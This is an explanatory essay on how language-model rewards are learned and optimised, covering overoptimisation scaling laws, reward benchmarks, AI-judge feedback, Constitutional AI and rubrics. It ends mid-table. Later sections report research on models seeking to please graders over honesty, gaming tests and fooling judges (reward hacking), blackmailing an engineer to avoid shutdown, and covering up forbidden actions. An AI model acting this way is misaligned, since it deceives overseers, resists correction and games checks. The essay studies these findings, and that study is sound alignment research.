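The advantage of recognizing good text over specifying it is most reliable when everything that matters is on the page and an annotator has time to read it. This is true of judging tone, clarity and vividness, or whether a letter of condolence would comfort or offend. It is nearly true of judging a short summary next to its source, although annotators took shortcuts even on that task.

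To judge a long report, a program or a legal claim, an annotator has to work through it slowly or check something outside the text. Annotators can compare such texts accurately only if the developer pays for time, expertise, tools or AI assistance. Otherwise, training may teach the model to produce errors that a quick check misses. Even with these resources, annotators may not be able to compare plans and research proposals reliably, because the comparison depends on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

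Users' ratings of personal advice are unreliable even when the text is easy to read, because an answer can please people without helping them. An annotator with no stake in the answer may judge it better, provided they follow guidelines against rewarding agreement for its own sake.

One answer can belong to several of these groups. The letter to the landlord has a tone, a legal claim and an uncertain effect on the landlord. A developer could have a different judge assess each, but would first have to list them and decide how much each counts.

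## What happens when a learned reward is optimised?

Even if specialists check every legal claim and every comparison picks the better letter, the reward model still has to score letters that no specialist has read, and it will get some wrong. Training then raises the probability of the letters that score highest, whether they did so because they are good or because the reward model scored them too high.

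Suppose a reward model scores ten letters of equal quality, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring letter will score about 1.5 points above the average, and all of that lead is error. If the letters' true quality varies as much as the errors do, the top-scoring letter will lead by about 2.2 points, and about half of that lead reflects better quality.

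Errors like these inflate the score but don't make the letters worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, average quality keeps rising with the score. Answers get worse only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as depending on features of the answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers longer than any the annotators saw, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

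### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this effect with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth, calling it the "gold" reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised answers against the small models, and checked the results against the gold reward. The labels were correct by definition, so any harm came from reward-model training and not from the comparisons.

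The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the software samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the policy a known distance from the starting model, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The true reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

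| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, six samples bring three quarters of the possible gain. A developer who samples 22,000 answers does no better than one who samples six. The reward model's own score would typically keep rising, so the developer could not use it to detect the problem. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

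Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), which declines more gradually. It also moved the policy much further for the same gain, so distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the true reward against the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy started with better answers and so gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. So in this experiment, a more capable policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

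Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

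Gao and colleagues caution that their gold reward may have a lot in common with the reward models trained to imitate it, so their numbers might not hold for human judgements. The general pattern probably does, since Stiennon's human annotators had already found that summaries improved and then got worse as optimisation increased.

### Twenty-four times the data

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons can mention at most 2M answers, and it reveals nothing about the rest. The most a policy can do with the data is pick the best of the answers that it mentions and that suit the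 prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 log N), so

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt.

If one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, the 60,000 comparisons that OpenAI collected for each of its first summarising tasks set a limit of 3.8 standard deviations. With Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, the limit is 4.5, so raising it by about a fifth takes about 24 times as much data. The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so each doubling of the data justifies letting the policy move only about 0.7 further in KL divergence.

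Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Plain log M explained 99.0%, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. They picked or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements. A real reward model can also generalise to answers outside its data, which the theory doesn't account for.

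### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. This measures its accuracy on answers like the ones they collected, but policy training then searches for the highest-scoring answer of any kind. Researchers call this objective mismatch, because the reward model is trained for a different objective from the one the policy depends on.

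A reward model with a tiny average error can still lead to a large regret, which is the loss compared with the best policy. In an earlier example, the starting model gives an absurd answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points above all others. Suppose it deserves to be 8 points below them, so the error is 10 points. If the other scores are right, the average error over the starting model's answers is 0.00001 points, and a test on 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Yet with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimised policy gives the absurd answer almost every time, as before, and its regret is nearly 8 points.

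A low enough test error would rule this out, but it would have to be extremely low. Let ε be the average error on the data and q the probability of the rarest answer there. For a bad answer to outscore the best one, the errors on the two must add up to at least the true gap between them. Those errors contribute at least q times the gap to the average, so

regret ≤ ε/q.

This guarantee holds only if every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data. If the rarest answer has a one-in-a-million chance, keeping regret below 0.1 points requires an average error below one ten-millionth of a point. Real answers are much rarer. An answer of just twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and a letter to a landlord has hundreds of tokens.

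The bound describes the worst case, in which all the error falls on the answers where it does the most harm. Real errors may be more evenly spread. The bound also assumes that the policy is free to choose any answer. With a KL penalty, the absurd answer becomes dominant only when the penalty's weight falls below 2/log(1,000,000), or about 0.145. A developer who knew about the error could keep the weight above that value, but could also correct the score instead.

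Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of simple reward functions by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, who found that with enough comparisons, the fitted reward converges on the true one, but a policy trained on the ordinary estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which gives lower scores to answers the data barely covers, succeeds if the data covers the right answers well enough.

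### What does a benchmark score predict?

In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

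They checked what the scores predict in two ways. First, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers as the best for each question from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly with the quality of its picks (0.87).

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and direct preference optimisation on the same comparisons had raised it to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about that level, so nearly 19 points of extra accuracy made little difference. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had either started from a different line of models than the policy or learned from prompts unlike those used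 to train the policy. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap for reward models from another line. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself.

The amount of optimisation may explain part of the contrast. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the starting model, so the reward model mostly scores that model's ordinary answers. Training can move the policy much further, until it produces answers unlike any in the benchmark.

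Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training too. If all the scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when their order is perfect. Gaps between equally good answers cause a different problem, which one category of *RewardBench 2* tests with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model scores "red" half a point above "green". With a penalty weight of 0.05, which Malik and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

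### When the policy models its grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. More recent models can at least reason about what is scoring them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They use "grader" for any automated process that scores a model's output, including a reward model.

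If a grader rewards the behaviour its developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that does what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

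| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend was similar on 14 coding tests with harmless questions of style, such as whether to use double quotes, where the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to documents.

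Researchers obtained these results by implanting beliefs in versions of o3 that had not been through safety training. The documents in the promise test described a grader that runs automatic checks, not one trained on human comparisons. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt made during a training course, compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks and did not find the effect.

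Why would training favour pleasing the grader at all? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple account of which behaviours spread. Beam's developers used an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how common it is, grows in proportion to

share of attempts that show it × average advantage of those attempts,

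where the advantage is how far an attempt scores above the others for that prompt, in standard deviations. A habit found in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gets 0.05 on this measure. A strategy found in one attempt in a hundred with an advantage of 2 gets only 0.02, so it spreads more slowly at first. It speeds up as it becomes more common. Beam's developers report that these two quantities, measured before reinforcement learning, predicted how behaviours would change better than their starting frequency alone.

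Training could favour working out what the grader rewards, because this can raise reward in any environment, while a trick for one kind of task works only there. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at first. Real training is becoming very varied. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts current reinforcement learning for agents at about a million environments, and Beam's run at over 100 million attempts. It is still uncertain whether the toy model describes such runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait.

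A policy that reasons about its grader is a problem for written rewards as well as learned ones, because it may work out a loophole instead of finding it by chance. The two kinds of reward differ more in how developers can repair them.

### Repairing a reward that nobody can read

When a written reward goes wrong, developers can look for the faulty line, but a reward model has billions of parameters and no line that rewards length or legal citations. Developers therefore have to read the answers it scores highest and guess what they have in common.

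When developers find a fault, they can add a written correction to the learned score, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their rule about full stops. Such a correction is easy to add and anyone can read it, but it covers only faults that somebody has noticed, and it may not fully fix even those. In the 2024 study of direct preference optimisation and similar methods, a correction for length changed how well the policy did at a given distance from the starting model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

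A stronger KL penalty is just as easy to apply, since the developer only changes one number. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. To benefit from stopping early, a developer needs to know when the true reward has peaked. The reward model's score doesn't show this, so the developer has to pay people to judge the policy's answers at intervals during training.

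Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Training can use the lowest of their scores, or lower the average when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or other pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation, but according to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If each of five reward models has a one-in-ten chance of overrating a bad answer, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 times. But errors are rarely independent. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons can all pick up the same shortcut, and those built on the same language model can inherit the same leanings, like the preferences for "freedom" and "love" in Llama and Gemma.

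New comparisons can correct the reward model itself, but only if the responses being compared differ in the feature it misjudges. Suppose training has led the policy to cite a statute in every letter, whether or not it applies. Any two of these letters contain a citation, so whatever the reward model adds for citing a statute cancels out of the difference between their scores. Annotators can pick the better letter every time without correcting that fault. By including letters from an earlier version of the policy, the developer can get pairs in which only one letter has a needless citation.

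Gao and colleagues estimate what fresh data is worth. If the developer divides the training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one, their formula predicts that the final true reward rises by

β d log k.

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, training against a single reward model gives a true reward of 4.2, while four stages give 7.7. This assumes that each stage follows the same curve and that the distances add up, but the researchers had not tested either assumption over repeated rounds. Shortening the stages can't increase the gain indefinitely. Fresh comparisons also don't reduce the loss from purely random errors.

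Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model or a language model. The formula assumes that every round also brings new judgments from whoever defines a good answer. If the same reward model scores the new answers, its old errors remain.

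## Can written principles and AI judges replace human comparisons?

Collecting new human judgements for every round of training is expensive, but a language model can compare two answers for a few cents or less. Researchers call a model's comparisons or scores AI feedback. Someone still has to tell the model what to prefer, just as human annotators need guidelines, and the best-known method does this with a short list of written principles.

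### Sixteen principles and a neighbour's wifi

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles and used them in two stages.

The first stage produces examples to imitate. The researchers began with a model they had trained on human comparisons to be helpful only. When a user asked it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. They repeated this cycle four times per prompt, picking a principle at random each time, then trained a pretrained model to imitate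 the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones. The critiques often made inaccurate or overstated points, but the revisions were generally less harmful, and large models did almost as well without the critique.

The second stage is ordinary preference-based training with a model as the annotator. The policy writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm. Another language model, the judge, reads both answers along with one principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. They trained one reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

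Unlike a bare choice, a label that gives a probability records some of the strength of a preference. But when the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers tried limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, then settled on 40% to 60% because that worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So the researchers used trial and error to set the largest gap a label could specify, as designers do with reward functions.

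Annotators judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also hardly ever gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the AI labels, because the human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had led annotators to reward evasion. For the new test, the researchers told annotators that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections, so the human-labelled model was judged by a newer standard than the one it was trained on.

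The method's main practical advantage is that a developer can rewrite a principle and run the judge again without buying new human comparisons. Bai and colleagues did this when too much training made their model scold users and tell them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated answers, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve, though they did not measure by how much.

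Because a few written principles replace many human labels, the wording of each one matters more. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. The wording also leaves a lot to the judge. For example, a principle that favors what a wise, ethical and friendly person would say doesn't settle whether to tell a tenant with a broken boiler to withhold the rent, so the judge's choice depends on its training.

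### Testing AI labels against human ones

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came much closer than *Constitutional AI* to comparing human and AI labels on equal terms. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of answers that people had already compared. They then trained a much smaller model with each set of labels and asked people to judge the results.

| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
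|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people had no significant preference between the two policies on summaries or helpful dialogue, even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue). This is another case where a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy.

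Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based these estimates on list prices for GPT-4 and Google's annotation service, not on the costs of their own experiment, and left out the cost of training annotators.

The judge's instructions made more difference than the switch from people to AI. A basic prompt asked only which summary was better, while a detailed one defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked the judge to reason before answering. The detailed prompt raised agreement with human labels only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained on its labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. This compares only two policies, so it may not hold in general. Longer prompts did not always help. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the reasoning step, cut agreement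 to 69.8%.

The researchers also tried removing the reward model. During training, the judge gave each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average,

s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), summed over i from 1 to 10,

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3 produces a score of 7.1. People preferred summaries trained this way 60% of the time to those from a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size. The method also avoids the problem of a reward model that has only seen answers from an old policy. The reward is now a few sentences of English plus a model that interprets them.

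Since then, AI labels have become much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and AI labels on a fixed budget. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, and an AI-made one at about one cent for dialogue and two cents for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-made ones for dialogue. The researchers trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on data from each source, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with direct preference optimisation. An AI judge compared the models' outputs with reference answers.

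At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-made data did at least as well as any of the human datasets. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. On helpfulness, the best human dataset became competitive only at $13,000 (10,000 comparisons), where it beat the best AI-made result for two of the three models. On summaries, it never caught up. The Llama model's summaries beat the reference 72% of the time with AI-made data and 59% with human data. A small amount of human data even made the Qwen model worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and rose above 41% only after about 6,000.

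These results favour AI data mainly because it is cheaper. Even $100 bought almost 10,000 AI-made dialogue comparisons, so for two of the models, 10,000 human comparisons did better than at least as many AI-made ones. The two kinds of data also differed in the answers being compared. A fairly recent model wrote the answers in the AI-made pairs, while the human comparisons of summaries came from Stiennon's 2020 project. Because training began with imitation, better-written answers would have improved the results whether a person or a model had picked them. An AI judge also decided which model won, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other on a sample of 50 comparisons per task. The study is good evidence about what a small team should buy, but weaker evidence that a model judges as well as a person.

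Combining human and AI labels has not helped much. Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones was no better than using human labels alone, and most of the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tried did worse than the better source by itself. The Skywork team did benefit from combining people and models, but it used annotators' checks to decide which AI labels to trust. The case for human labels may also be stronger where accuracy matters. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a hybrid method that researchers developed after finding that AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct.

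### One judge, one set of habits

Factors unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, can sway an AI judge. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. To correct for this, the researchers asked the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives 80% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, so the bias produces a tie instead of a false preference. The tie doesn't help the reward model learn which answer is better, but it does no harm.

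Length bias is harder to deal with, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the researchers had cut the shorter answer off partway, all five usually preferred the complete one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. The judges also differed in how much they favoured answers from particular models, including those in their own family. A developer who changes judges may therefore change what the policy learns about length, even if the written principles stay the same.

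Newer judges seem to have fewer of these problems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little order bias in some of the strongest models, and length effects about a tenth the size of those in studies from around 2023, though the length result comes from one set of instructions and one way of varying length. Accuracy has improved too. On JudgeBench, a test with hard pairs of answers, agreement with the correct labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

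Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. The judge that labelled Banerjee's dialogue data voted on each pair 32 times, and on average 92% of its votes agreed with the majority. That rules out much random error, but a judge that always favors a confident tone will also be consistent. Some individual habits cancel out across many annotators, whereas a single judge applies the same habit to every label, and the policy can learn to exploit it during training.

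The problem may grow as the policy improves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) recreates this situation with mathematics problems. The policy starts out about as good at them as a smaller, fixed judge, but soon overtakes it. The researchers can check every answer against a key, so they can tell when the policy is fooling the judge instead of solving the problem. As the title states, training with debate reduced this reward hacking. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so a developer would find it much harder to notice that the judge was being fooled.

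### Teaching the reasons

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, the principles affect the policy only through the judge's labels. A developer can also train the policy on text that explains the principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic to fix a failure in earlier Claude models. When acting as agents in fictional tests, the models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, which had not taught them how to behave as agents.

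Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
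| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

The advice examples worked best for their size, even though the model in them only talks to a user and never has to act. To make them, Claude drafted an answer, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and rewrote it to fit. Without that rewrite, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Using a reward model learned from preferences was less successful. The researchers had tried using Anthropic's existing one to select good examples of the test-like dilemmas, and the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think the reward model was a poor judge of behaviour in such situations.

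Training on near-copies of the tests improved the scores on those tests but not on a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit too. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in an environment that encourages it.

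Anthropic was more cautious seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the company's team that studies what happens inside models, warns that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

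OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and Anthropic followed its documents with examples of good conversations, so both results may be right. But as with a reward model, a developer has to test separately whether a model trained on a principle will follow it in situations unlike the training examples.

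### Having a model write the formula

Language models can also draft and revise ordinary reward functions, which people can read and which need no judge during training. In Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 wrote rewards that outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

This makes formulas much easier to write, but Eureka still needed a human-written measure of success to pick the best of GPT-4's drafts. More recent systems can still go wrong when the description leaves something out, as the care robot did when it pressed too hard on its patient's arm. For text, the code would need a judge to tell whether a letter of condolence is kind.

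### Who can object?

Replacing annotators with a judge also changes who helps decide what counts as good. Forty annotators may disagree with one another, ask what an instruction means, or favour answers the developer did not expect. If enough of them are tenants who have needed legal aid, that will affect the reward. When one company writes the principles and one model applies them, these disagreements never enter the data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and say that a wider group of people should help rewrite such principles.

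They also give the main reply to the objection. Human labels often stay private, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of choices, whereas anyone can read 16 sentences. They argue that a developer always has some set of principles, even if it remains hidden. Annotators also had less influence than the objection suggests, since OpenAI and Meta had selected theirs partly for agreeing with the researchers.

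People debate published principles in a way they could not debate a spreadsheet of preferences. Anthropic's current text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is 20,000 words long and plays a central part in training Claude. On the legal podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses it and how far it resembles constitutional law. A commentary on the website Lawfare argues that the company is trying to build a person, and examines what sort of person the text describes.

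But people who can criticise the published principles may not be able to change them, and those principles are not the whole specification. Anthropic says that it may give Claude further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, which should never conflict with the constitution. Training also depends on how the AI judge interprets the principles. For example, a tenants' union could object to a published principle that discouraged withholding rent. If the judge instead interpreted "ethical" as discouraging it, the union would have nothing to object to unless the company also published the judge's decisions.

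## Do rubrics and automatic checks make rewards specifiable again?

When an AI judge is given only a general principle, such as "give ethical advice", it has to work out what that means for a tenant with a broken boiler. A developer can go back to writing the reward, either as criteria for that particular prompt, which leave less to the judge, or as a program that checks the answer, which leaves even less.

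### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, the training software can compare the model's final answer with a known one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it can run the model's program on a set of tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. They need no annotators or reward model, and they work equally well on answers unlike any seen before, because the check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

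A verifiable reward is still a proxy. Faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and the model in Wen's experiment learned to write programs that passed two easy tests but failed the rest. But a developer who finds such a gap can add more tests.

Most requests for writing or advice have no known answer to compare a response with, because many different responses could be good. Programs can check only some of what a user asks for. A program can confirm that a letter of condolence has three paragraphs and names the person who died, but not that it would comfort anyone. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify 8,887 automatically checkable requirements in about 5,000 prompts from a collection built around explicit instructions. Nearly a third of these requirements asked for particular words,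 22% set the number of paragraphs, and 18% specified how the text should begin.

### Scoring an answer on a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a prompt. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether each criterion holds, and software adds up the results. Good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. If w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 when the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

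R = [sum of w · g over good features + sum of |w| · (1 − g) over faults] / sum of all |w|.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. The table applies it, with made-up criteria, to two answers to the tenant.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant to send the landlord a dated letter | 5 | Yes | Yes |
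| Says where to get free legal help | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests withholding rent without mentioning the risk of eviction | −4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75 | (5 + 3 + 0)/12 = 0.67 |

Answer A wins, but if the penalty were 2 instead of 4, B would win by 0.80 to 0.70. Somebody has to choose that weight, just as somebody has to choose the penalty for a crash. A would still score 0.75 if it also cited a law that doesn't exist, because no criterion covers invented laws.

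OpenAI used written rules like these for safety before rubrics became common. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that when annotators lack precise instructions, training on their comparisons can make a model overcautious or judgmental. They wrote rules, including one that refusals should not be judgmental, and had a language model grade answers against them, using only a small amount of human data. Their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI said it had used the method in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. The method suits refusals because a company can decide fairly exactly how it wants them to read.

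### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

A chatbot's training prompts cover far more than refusals, and writing a rubric for each one by hand would take a long time. Weng and colleagues have models do it before training starts, without seeing any answers. GPT-5 reads each prompt and writes the weighted criteria. A smaller model turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs. During training, the judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0). It also gives the whole answer a mark out of 10 without using the rubric. For prompts with checkable requirements, the reward is

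R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α),

where s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of programs the answer passes, s_g is the overall mark divided by 10, and α is the weight of that mark. With α = 1, an answer that scores 0.75 on the rubric, passes one of two checks and gets 6 out of 10 earns (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.62.

The researchers collected no human comparisons for this, yet their best version scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained on 26 million comparisons. On RM-Bench, where the hardest pairs set a polished but worse answer against a plainer, better one, the Skywork model scored higher, 92.8 to 91.1.

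Human judgements may still be necessary despite these results. With only the overall mark, the same judge already scored 80.0 and 87.5 on the two benchmarks, so most of its ability came from its earlier training, which may well have included people's preferences. The table shows what each part of the reward added for two Qwen judges on RewardBench 2. The middle column covers only prompts with exact instructions.

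| What the reward includes | Stronger judge | Stronger judge, exact instructions | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
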